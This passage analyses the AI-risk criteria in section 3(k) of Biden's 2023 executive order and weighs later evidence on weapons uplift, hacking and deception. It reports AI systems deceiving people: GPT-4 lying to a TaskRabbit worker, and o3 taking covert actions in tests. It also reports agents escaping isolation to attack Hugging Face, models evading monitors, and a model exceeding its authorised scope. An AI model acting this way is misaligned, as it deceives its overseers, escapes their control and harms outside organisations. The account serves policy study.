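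Even if no finished model had crossed the threshold by January 2025, the duty still had something to apply to. It covered companies that intended to train such a model, so a company planning a very large run for early 2025 would have had to report it in 2024. It also covered the clusters. Tim Fist calculated in the CNAS notes that a cluster at the order's limit would need about 50,000 of the best chips then available, roughly three times the capacity that OpenAI had probably used for GPT-4. Developers typically get about 30 per cent of a cluster's theoretical speed, so a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take

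10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (0.3 × 10<sup>20</sup>) ≈ 3.3 million seconds,

or about 39 days. The same cluster could reach the biological threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> in just under an hour. This gives some idea of how much more cautious the drafters were about models trained on biological data.

A developer with a cluster half that size could do the same run in 77 days and would not have to report the cluster, though it would still have to report the model. In a separate provision, Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with hacking. For the time being, a model counted only if the customer used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and trained it on a cluster above the limit. Fist pointed out that a foreign customer could therefore avoid the rule by using a smaller cluster and training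 for longer.

### What companies told the government

On 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, the bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish the answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence. The public therefore does not know what any company reported, including whether any mentioned a test for deception.

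Eight months later the bureau estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. That range is wide for an agency that had already surveyed the industry, perhaps because it was protecting confidential answers.

The order required companies to report the results of red-team tests based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. Until NIST issued that guidance, companies had to include the results of any red-team tests they had run on four subjects: helping non-state actors with biological weapons, finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them, using software or tools to influence "real or virtual events", and self-replicating or propagating.

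This interim list matches the definition in section 3(k) poorly. Its weapons item is narrower, because it leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its cyber item is nearly the same. The list omits deception and adds self-replication.

The interim list clearly covered testing whether a model could copy itself to a rented server, but it did not mention testing whether the model would lie to its supervisors about the copy. The companies' voluntary commitments of July 2023 had the same gap. The most likely explanation is that the drafters took the interim list from the commitments and the definition from the research paper by Anderljung and colleagues, and that nobody reconciled the two.

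The list was also easy to satisfy, because it covered only testing "that the company has conducted". A company that had never tested for self-replication could comply without reporting anything about it.

### Weapons, hacking and control within the order

Biden gave the weapons criterion its own subsection, 4.4. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It then had to report to the president on which types of model were risky and recommend how to regulate their training, release and use. The Defense Department had 120 days to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. The White House science office had 180 days to set up a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA. Agencies that funded biological research would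 then require scientists to buy from suppliers who followed the framework. Screening would hinder a would-be bioterrorist regardless of which AI model they used, if any.

The order gave hacking similar attention in subsection 4.3. Agencies had to assess every year how AI might make power grids and other critical infrastructure easier to attack. The Defense Department and Homeland Security each had 180 days to complete a trial of AI for finding and fixing flaws in government systems, and 270 days to report the results. These requirements were in addition to the rules on foreign cloud customers.

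Section 4, which contains the order's main provisions on safety and security, has no subsection on the evasion criterion and does not mention deception by a model or the evasion of human control. Biden told NIST to develop ways of testing for harmful capabilities and gave cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples. He also told the Energy Department to build testing tools, and listed nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure and energy-security threats.

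Disinformation led to more work than one of the definition's three criteria, even though the drafters had left it out of the definition. The order has a separate subsection on AI-generated images, audio and text, with successive deadlines for a report on labelling and detection, then guidance, then instructions to agencies. This fits what Bruce Reed said about Biden's alarm at fake images of himself.

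The government's structure explains part of the difference. It already had departments with staff, laboratories and legal powers for dealing with weapons and hacking, so Biden could add AI to their work. No department was responsible for AI that misleads the people overseeing it. No agency had a deadline for studying the subject, though one could have done so under the general instruction to write guidelines for testing dual-use foundation models. The order's definition of red-teaming also includes unforeseen behaviour.

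The assignments then shaped the agencies' reports. Homeland Security's report on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats left out the evasion criterion because Biden had asked only about those weapons. He asked NTIA about the benefits and risks of publishing model weights, and the risks he mentioned were that people might retrain a model or remove its safeguards. NTIA went slightly beyond this by discussing the evasion of human control in an endnote, where it called the risk speculative.

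### The proposed reporting rule

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed turning its one-time survey into a permanent reporting requirement. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register, would require a quarterly notice from anyone planning a training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations in the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. If the rule had been in force, a company planning a run for February 2025 would have had to disclose it by 15 October 2024.

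The bureau also settled details that could affect whether a company was covered. Training a model consists largely of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third, and the bureau counted each step as two operations. A company that counted each step as one might think it had used 8×10<sup>25</sup> operations when the official figure was 1.6×10<sup>26</sup>. For clusters, the bureau dropped the condition that the machines share a data centre and raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It left biological models to a separate survey.

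It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. That is about 333 hours for each of 15 companies, or roughly two months of one employee's time. This was little work for a company that could afford tens of thousands of advanced chips.

The rule's list of definitions includes the evasion criterion in full, but the criterion would again have had no effect on who had to report, because any AI training run above the threshold would have triggered the requirement. When explaining the rule's purpose, the bureau quoted the order's definition without its three examples, then repeated the interim list, including self-replication. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), gave cyber attacks and weapons of mass destruction as its examples of dangerous capabilities and did not mention human control.

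The law behind the rule, the Defense Production Act, may partly explain this. It required the bureau to explain how the reports would help American industry support national defence. The bureau therefore wrote at length about whether AI models would work reliably in missile launchers and surveillance equipment, and whether foreign hackers could disable them. It worried that products containing these models might behave unpredictably and cause fatal accidents.

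But the law explains the bureau's emphasis better than it explains the omission of deception. The bureau could easily have justified a question about deception, because a model that conceals its failures from its testers is a serious problem for anyone who wants to put it in a weapon. Its rule also allowed questions about "other information" on safety, reliability and national security risks, a catch-all missing from Biden's list of what companies must report. The bureau might have used this provision to ask about deception, but nothing in the Federal Register text indicates that it planned to.

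AGORA (2024), an online database of AI laws and policies, described the rule as not finalised in an entry based on a copy from 15 November. Two months later, Trump revoked the order that the rule was meant to carry out.

### Guidance about malicious users

The Safety Institute's guide was the agencies' most detailed work on dual-use foundation models. The loss-of-control reading of the evasion criterion was hard to fit into its method, which was built around people misusing a model. The Institute advised developers to start by writing "threat profiles", each specifying a dangerous capability, a person or group who might use it, and the harmful task they might accomplish. For a biological weapon, a profile might list skill at solving laboratory problems, a disgruntled graduate student, and growing a pathogen. The developer would then estimate how much the model helped compared with other tools,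 decide how much risk was acceptable, and have a red team act as the student.

If the concern is that a model will hide failed safety tests from its developer, the capability and the task are easy to specify, but there is no malicious user unless the developer treats the model itself as one. The Institute's advice on safeguards doesn't help either, because it is mostly about keeping dangerous people from using a model's abilities. The first draft listed deception among the possible kinds of misuse but didn't develop the idea, and the second draft dropped it.

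Limiting the draft to misuse was partly a sensible division of labour, since misuse is a large subject and the Institute was open about leaving others out. In *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that advanced AI may escape human control, praised the draft as an important step and noted the need for later guidance on accidents and misalignment.

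By January 2025, the U.S. AI Safety Institute had added two appendices on applying its advice, one on chemical and biological misuse (about sixteen pages) and one on cyber misuse. These gave companies practical guidance on two of the order's three criteria.

The guide also affected the reporting duty, because companies would stop using the interim list once NIST had written its guidance on red-teaming. If the finished guide had served as that guidance, companies would have reported on tests of misuse, and self-replication might have dropped out of the reporting duty too. NIST could have prevented this by writing separate guidance on loss of control, but it ran out of time to finish even the misuse guide. In *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NIST invited comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025, nearly two months after the order was revoked.

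### The October 2024 memorandum

In the order, Biden also asked for a memorandum on AI and national security, which he signed on 24 October 2024. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made the Safety Institute the government's main contact for voluntary testing of AI models. Within 180 days, if companies cooperated, the Institute was to test at least two of the most advanced models before their release.

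Officials had by now written several lists of dangerous capabilities, and their treatment of human control changed each time.

| List | Weapons | Cyber attacks | Closest to loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition in section 3(k), October 2023 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws | Evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation |
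| Interim list for company reports, October 2023 | Biological | Finding flaws and developing exploits | Self-replication; using tools to influence events |
| Safety Institute's known misuse risks, July 2024 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Automated attacks | None |
| Memorandum's tests before release, October 2024 | Biological and chemical | Help with attacks | Carrying out malicious behaviour autonomously; automating the development and deployment of other dangerous models |

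In the memorandum, autonomy replaced deception. Elsewhere in it, Biden listed "system autonomy" beside cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as a subject for the Institute's tests. This was the first instruction to test in these documents that gave something close to loss of control equal standing with the other dangers.

Autonomy and deception are different problems, though. An AI agent that runs a hacking campaign for a week without help is highly autonomous even if it reports every step truthfully. A chatbot that answers one question at a time has very little autonomy but could still lie to the engineer checking its work. A test of autonomy might well miss such a chatbot.

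The phrase "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" is ambiguous in the same way as the evasion criterion, because the malice could come from a criminal who starts the agent or only from the agent itself. The item on automating the development of other models is clearer evidence that somebody in the White House had thought further about control than officials' interviews suggest. If one AI system could build and launch others, people might lose track of how many were running and what they could do.

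The memorandum's detailed instructions still gave less attention to autonomy than to weapons and hacking. Biden told the National Security Agency to develop classified tests for cyber attacks, and the Energy Department to develop them for nuclear and radiological risks. The Energy Department had to test models as they were and, where appropriate, after extra training that might make them more dangerous, which matches the order's concern with easy modification. Several departments were to plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats. The published text contains no such programme for autonomy. Biden's list of subjects on which the Institute should advise developers included how to measure capabilities relevant to biological and chemical weapons and cyber attacks, but did not mention autonomy. The memorandum also has a classified annex, which may contain further instructions.

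Biden kept the order's definitions, so the evasion criterion formally remained. But he based the tests on a new term, "frontier AI model", for a general-purpose system whose scores on widely accepted public benchmarks are close to the best. Officials would never need to update this standard, because it rises with the best scores. However, a model stops being a frontier model once competitors score far enough above it, even if it is as dangerous as before.

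The memorandum also touches on passive loss of control in a section on the government's own use of AI. One risk it lists is that poorly trained staff may rely too heavily on AI systems, which is known as automation bias. Agencies had to provide training and human oversight for their most consequential uses of AI. These rules address overreliance by officials rather than misleading output from a model, but an official who checks the output carefully is better able to notice either problem.

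The earliest deadline for the new testing programmes was 120 days, which fell in February 2025, and the Institute's tests of two models were due that April. Both dates came after Biden left office in January.

### Whether anyone could have tested for deception

The drafters can reasonably argue that methods for testing deception hardly existed in 2023. A model might also deceive its examiners, so a duty to pass such a test would have been nearly meaningless and might have given false comfort.

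This is a good reason for not setting a pass mark, but a weaker one for leaving deception off the interim list, because the order required companies to share only the results of tests they had already run. If the list had included deception, companies that had tested for it would have reported their results, and the others would have had no extra work. The drafters did include self-replication, which was also a new subject for testing.

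The methods for testing misuse were immature too. In January 2025 the Institute still described its whole approach to misuse as "nascent" and acknowledged that the best ways of measuring dangerous capabilities were changing. Its first draft had warned that a model might look dangerous in a cheap test but not in a realistic one. Bad actors were hard to imitate, and the necessary experts were scarce. The Institute nevertheless published two drafts of advice on misuse and asked outsiders to improve them, so it could also have written a shorter, more tentative guide to deception.

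Research could help develop the missing tools for measuring this danger. In the memorandum, Biden told eight agencies to prioritise work on AI safety and trustworthiness. He suggested this might include interpretability, the study of how models work inside, which could eventually help people detect deception without relying on the model's answers. This deserves some credit, but it came a year after the order and had no deadline, and interpretability was one suggestion in a long list that also included detecting fake images.

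The assignments are fairly strong evidence that the administration gave the evasion criterion a much lower priority than the other two. Officials may have judged that weapons and hacking were more immediate dangers, which was a defensible view in 2023, when most AI models only answered questions. The lack of tests can't fully explain the difference, because the biosecurity study that Biden ordered from the National Academies did not depend on a finished test. He could have asked for a similar study of how AI models might deceive their developers.

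## What tests and incidents show about the three capabilities

In March 2023, seven months before Biden signed the order, OpenAI published the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which included findings from outside experts it had let test GPT-4 for all three dangers. The order's drafters could have read these findings, which are a useful baseline for judging whether the criteria described capabilities that models had or only ones that people feared.

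Tests and incidents can show roughly whether AI models developed these capabilities. They are poor evidence of what officials understood in 2023, because a forecast can come true for reasons the forecaster never considered.

### What GPT-4 could do

OpenAI's testers researched the same weapons-related questions with GPT-4 and with ordinary search engines. GPT-4 made the research faster, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. OpenAI thought the information would be most useful to people without formal scientific training, who roughly match the order's "non-experts". But GPT-4's answers were often too vague to use, its longer answers contained more mistakes, and the testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances. OpenAI concluded that access to the model was not enough to make a weapon, since an attacker would also need materials and equipment.

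One tester connected GPT-4 to a set of chemistry tools and had it look for purchasable chemicals similar to a harmless leukaemia drug. When the tester tried to buy one, the supplier insisted on a university or laboratory address but then delivered the compound to the tester's home. OpenAI did not know whether the home delivery was a mistake. The remaining barrier was the supplier's address check, which retraining the model would not strengthen.

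The order's cyber criterion requires both discovering and exploiting software flaws, and GPT-4 was weak at both, especially exploitation. In tests, it could explain some flaws in a program if the code was short enough for it to read at once, but it performed poorly when asked to exploit them. It was also less effective than existing tools at finding new flaws.

OpenAI gave early versions of GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, to test whether the model could evade human control. ARC found it ineffective at copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding being shut down. The order's definition also covers models that could easily be modified to gain such abilities, but ARC could not give GPT-4 extra training, so its tests provide little evidence about what a modified version could have done.

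In one of ARC's tasks, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. GPT-4 deceived the worker, but it did so to carry out the researchers' task, and the researchers could see everything it did.

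The same is true of most of the examples Park and colleagues collected in August 2023. They found over a dozen AI systems that had learned to deceive, many of them in games. Meta had tried to make its system CICERO largely honest when it played *Diplomacy*, a board game about alliances and conquest. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, promised England to defend it, and then told Germany it was ready to attack. This is good evidence that training can produce deception a developer has tried to prevent, but it does not show a system escaping supervision.

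Paul Scharre was therefore fair to call all three risks "somewhat speculative", though the evidence for them was uneven. GPT-4 already offered novices some help with research on weapons. It could deceive people but could not evade human control, and it was weak at hacking. The most definite forecast came from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. According to Bill Drexel in the CNAS notes, Amodei told a Senate hearing in July 2023 that, by a straightforward extrapolation from existing systems, AI would dramatically accelerate bioweapons efforts within two to three years.

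### Novices in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, attempting tasks that model how a scientist builds a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned half of them to use the internet alone and half to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The participants' only instruction was safety training and four hours on how to use language models. They received a goal and a list of supplies, some irrelevant, and had to work out the rest.

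The core sequence was to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a type of virus used in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with access to models completed it (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The group with models did better in smaller ways. Of that group, 68.8 per cent kept the cells alive and growing, against 55.3 per cent of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that having a model made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with a lower chance of success, no change, or more than double the chance. They also devised the pooled analysis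 after the fact, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

The main result offers limited reassurance because so few people in either group completed the sequence. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent in the internet group and 40 per cent in the other group. They calculated that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Doubling the odds would raise a success rate of 6.6 per cent to about 12.3 per cent. An official might well call that increase substantial, but the trial would have missed it almost two times in three.

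The participants may also have got less out of the models than they could have. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because videos make it easier to learn what healthy cells look like. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Two in five participants with access to the models never uploaded a picture to one. This suggests that practice or better software could increase uplift even if the models stayed the same.

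Participants mostly used systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the trial ended. The trial is decent evidence that no model of October 2023 substantially helped novices with this kind of laboratory work, since much better models barely did so in 2025. It is poor evidence about the models of late 2026, because developers have since released several more capable generations. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

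The trial also did not test whether a model helps someone "acquire" a weapon or its ingredients, which is part of the criterion, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials. A real attacker would have to obtain the ingredients and then combine skills that the participants practised separately.

### Which barrier?

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, found far more uplift. Novices worked on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and the interval, from 2.63 to 6.87, excludes a small effect. The models alone often did better than the novices who used them.

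These results are compatible because making a weapon takes both knowledge and manual skill, and a model can supply much more knowledge than skill. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two studies and concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. It also suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and notice bad answers. The order's term "non-experts" could include both groups.

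Whether recent models meet the weapons criterion therefore depends partly on how it is interpreted. If making the design stage much easier is enough, Zhang and colleagues provide fairly good evidence that they do, though the problems in their study were relevant to weapons without involving the design of one. If a model must make it substantially easier to end up with a working weapon, nobody has shown in a laboratory that any model does so.

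The type of weapon matters too. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Amazon, had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Most played a lone attacker with $7,500, and those in the nuclear group played a smuggler with $75,000. Some used an unreleased model from the start, some had only a search engine, and others planned without the model one day and revised their plans with it on another. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

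The researchers counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. Only the uplift in radiological plans met all three conditions.

| Type of weapon | Material uplift | Model's instructions rated as expert-level or better | Experts' average estimate that a model-assisted plan would deliver the weapon |
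|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% |

The last column gives the lower of two averages, one from technical experts and one from experts in terrorism and crime. The chemical row shows why good instructions do not establish uplift. The model often explained chemistry as well as an expert teacher would, but people with a search engine wrote plans that were nearly as good.

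These results support NTIA's recommendation that analysts consider the four kinds of weapon separately. Under the order, help with any one of them could be enough, so the Amazon model would arguably meet the criterion on its radiological results alone. Amazon later retrained the model and updated its filters, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The study's main weakness, which is unavoidable, is that the percentages are experts' guesses, since nobody carried out the plans.

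A test's result can also depend on what the model is compared with. When the AI company Reflection tested its Beam model, it gave ten novices Beam and ten others a rival model, Kimi K3, and asked them to plan the reconstruction of a virus. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives novices material help. This is very weak evidence, because the groups were small and did no laboratory work. The comparison could show whether Beam helped novices more than an existing model did, but not how much more either model helps than a search engine.

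### Why the companies were more worried

Hong and colleagues found no clear uplift, but at least one developer was treating its models as dangerous. OpenAI still rated GPT-4o as low risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), because it could not rule out that the model would give significant help to people with basic technical training. The tests behind the decision included trials of novices planning to acquire a biological weapon, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). Anthropic deployed Claude Opus 4.5 under the same standard that November.

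Participants in the laboratory trial used Claude Opus 4, the same model that Anthropic's decision concerned. The trial's result and the decision are compatible because they applied different standards of proof. A scientific trial tests whether there is enough evidence to conclude that a model helps, whereas Anthropic asked whether there was enough to conclude that it doesn't. An estimate of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, is not enough evidence for either conclusion.

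The order does not specify who bears the burden of proof. "Substantially lowering" suggests that someone should be able to show that a model has this effect, which favours the scientist's approach. But the order's main consequence was a reporting requirement, and it makes sense to require a report about a model whose danger nobody can rule out.

By 2026 Anthropic was using different thresholds. CB-1 covers help with chemical and biological weapons that already exist, and CB-2 covers new ones. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities in July, and later did the same for Claude Sonnet 5.5. It judged that its smaller Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited help to people who could not otherwise make such weapons. These decisions are evidence of how Anthropic weighed its results, but they do not prove that a novice could make a weapon. The company also has incentives in both directions,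 since strict protections annoy customers and a dangerous-sounding model attracts publicity.

The weapons criterion is about non-experts, but the more serious warning concerned well-resourced attackers and scientists. The system card *Claude Fable 5* (June 2026) says Anthropic decided that its strongest model, Mythos 5, fell short of CB-2, but that this was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That September, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026).

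Judgements about such experts are especially hard to check. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later decision, found that Anthropic relied mostly on people's experience of working with the model in exercises. The model showed poor strategic judgement, lacked expert-level ideas and gave badly calibrated advice. A company can't quickly repeat such exercises for every new model, and another panel might disagree about what counts as an expert-level idea.

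The two to three years in Amodei's forecast ended in July 2026. Public evidence does not show that AI had dramatically accelerated novices' efforts to make biological weapons by then. The evidence is less clear for well-resourced teams, and his forecast may have been about right for them. The drafters of the weapons criterion aimed at a real capability, but after three years of research, people can still disagree about whether AI meets the criterion because its central word, "substantially", is imprecise.

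### Hacking

The evidence for the cyber criterion is now the strongest of the three, though it was at first the weakest. In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o as low risk for both hacking and weapons. Two years later, it put a model in its highest category for hacking.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps, beginning with reconnaissance. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) compares several generations of models given the same computing budget. GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. In April, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of ten attempts.

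AISI's simulated attack is much better evidence than a quiz about computer security, because a model has to choose its own next step and recover from its mistakes. But the simulated network had no staff trying to stop the attack, and AISI did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeded there might still fail against a well-defended network.

Anthropic's own tests suggest that models have also improved at exploitation, which was GPT-4's weak point. *Claude Fable 5* reports that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as developing exploits, but only modestly higher than Mythos Preview.

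On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under the 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, this level includes models that can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and develop working exploits for them without human help. This description covers every part of the order's cyber criterion and is stricter in one respect, because the order does not require the targets to be well defended.

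OpenAI made the designation itself, and a company might exaggerate how powerful its product is. But OpenAI also restricted access to Astra's full cyber abilities, which costs it business, and OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company that July. The version of Astra on general release refuses advanced hacking requests, but this would not exempt it from section 3(k).

Astra now plainly meets the cyber criterion, and Mythos 5 probably does too. It is less clear when a model first met it, because the order gives no score at which an operation becomes powerful. A model that completes ten steps of a simulated attack might be able to launch powerful operations against careless targets but fail against everyone else. Officials applying the criterion in early 2026 could reasonably have disagreed about whether any model met it, but by September they could not.

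### Deception in tests

Researchers have also found that some models deceive the people supervising them, mostly in situations designed to encourage deception. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini for "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information from the user. The 26 evaluations differed from anything in the anti-scheming training the researchers were studying. Before that training, o3 took covert actions in 13 per cent of cases and o4-mini in 8.7 per cent.

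The researchers then trained the models to consult written principles against deception before acting. The rates fell to 0.4 and 0.3 per cent, a roughly thirtyfold drop in each case. But the models sometimes recognised that they were being tested, and they behaved better when they did. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of tests, in which case the models would behave less well outside tests.

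The 13 per cent figure measures how often o3 tried something covert in tests that gave it something to gain from deception. Ordinary users don't arrange such situations, so the figure doesn't mean that o3 deceived them in one conversation out of eight. It also doesn't measure how well o3 would have fooled a competent supervisor, which is what the evasion criterion depends on. A model that lied constantly but unconvincingly would do badly on Apollo's test and still fall outside the definition.

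The simulations by Huang and colleagues come closer to the criterion, since a model had to get past a monitor. The monitor was GPT-4.1, which is weaker than most of the models it was watching and checked the work only after a model had finished, so a better monitor would have caught more. Huang and colleagues also found that versions of Alibaba's Qwen models that reason at length before answering were more capable than versions that don't, but showed stronger misaligned motives. They describe their results as an early sign of a failure that "has not yet fully materialised".

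Sceptics think much of this research reflects the researchers' expectations more than the models themselves. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, compares it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, when scientists who badly wanted to find language in their animals relied on striking anecdotes and read too much into them. On this view, a model that lies in a contrived story about its own replacement may just be continuing the story, as it would when writing a villain's dialogue.

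This is a strong objection to claims about what models want, but a much weaker one to the evasion criterion, which doesn't mention motives. If a model writes a false safety report because such reports are common in stories about AI, its supervisor still receives a false report. The sceptics' better argument is that a few dramatic transcripts can't establish how often a model deceives people, or whether it would do so outside a staged scenario.

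*AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (2025), a survey by a large international team, describes deception as having gone from "a speculative concern to an empirically demonstrated risk". That is right if it means that models can deceive people and sometimes do so without being told to. The survey also claims that sufficiently capable systems with enough incentive will inevitably deceive when circumstances trigger it. The fall from 13 to 0.4 per cent is some evidence that deception is not inevitable, though the models may have recognised that they were being tested.

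### The attack on Hugging Face

The incident that comes closest to meeting the evasion criterion happened between 11 and 13 July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, about a week after the break-in, and then moved to contain them.

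METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published its findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. This differs slightly from the common description, repeated in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* (2026), that the models wanted to cheat on the evaluation.

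The sceptics' reading of this episode is quite persuasive. OpenAI had told the agents to hack things and then failed to contain them. The agents pursued a good score, as they had been trained to, and did not try to seize power or resist being switched off. On this reading, the incident was a serious containment failure for which OpenAI's engineers were responsible, and talk of rogue AI only confuses matters.

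Even if most of that is true, the incident is no less relevant to section 3(k). Nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and their supervisors had meant to keep them apart. The agents evaded human control and, for a week, human oversight. Because no person directed the evasion, the incident is a reason to take seriously the reading of the criterion on which the model itself escapes control. Bengio and colleagues would still not call it loss of control, because OpenAI regained control of the agents at a tolerable cost.

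It is harder to say whether the agents did it "through means of deception or obfuscation." Exchanging messages where supervisors are not looking might count as obfuscation, but the supervisors might equally have just failed to check there. METR's main findings describe agents that coordinated and overreached, but do not on their own establish that the agents gave their supervisors false information.

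The same doubt applies to Anthropic's incidents that year. The Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that in July the company disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations it had set up wrongly. A model that attacks the wrong target because of a faulty test has not necessarily deceived anyone.

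In September OpenAI shelved the planned release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the reason was internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). A model can exceed its scope openly, without the deception or obfuscation that section 3(k)'s third criterion requires. OpenAI's reason also concerned propensity, or what the model tends to do, which section 3(k) leaves out.

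The reports that best match the criterion's wording are also the least reliable. In November 2026 Axios published a story about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, citing more than two dozen sources. According to IBTimes UK's account of the story, some models hid how they had reached their answers or gave misleading explanations intended to satisfy human monitors, and in some tests keeping the systems under control had become difficult or impossible. If this is accurate, such concealment is what the drafters described. But the published account includes no rates or transcripts, and the unnamed staff may have remembered the worst cases best.

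### How good a forecast was it?

Later evidence has supported the evasion criterion, an idea that NTIA was still calling "as-yet speculative" in 2024. In October 2023, the publicly known cases were a few AI systems that had deceived opponents and strangers. Three years later, they also included models that hid things from supervisors in tests and agents that escaped a leading AI company's control for a week.

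The deception criterion has also held up better than the order's interim reporting list, which included self-replication instead of deception. But the drafters seem to have borrowed the criterion from the paper by Anderljung and colleagues, who therefore deserve more credit for its accuracy than the drafters do.

The third criterion, evading human control through deception or obfuscation, was only partly right about how control would fail. The most serious incident involved hundreds of agents working together to understand a scoring system, and the best-known decision to withhold a model involved one that exceeded its instructions. Neither case clearly depended on deception. The criterion's wording doesn't show whether its drafter understood why AI systems might escape control or copied a sentence that sounded right.

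## How later official definitions treat the same capabilities

Since 2023, officials in California, New York, Brussels and Washington have written lists of what a dangerous AI model might do. Comparing these lists with section 3(k) shows which parts of its wording those officials found usable. The comparison is poor evidence of what Biden's drafters understood, because the later officials knew more about AI, had different legal powers and could copy one another.

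In April 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and three colleagues proposed a framework for federal oversight of the most powerful models. In July 2025, the European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

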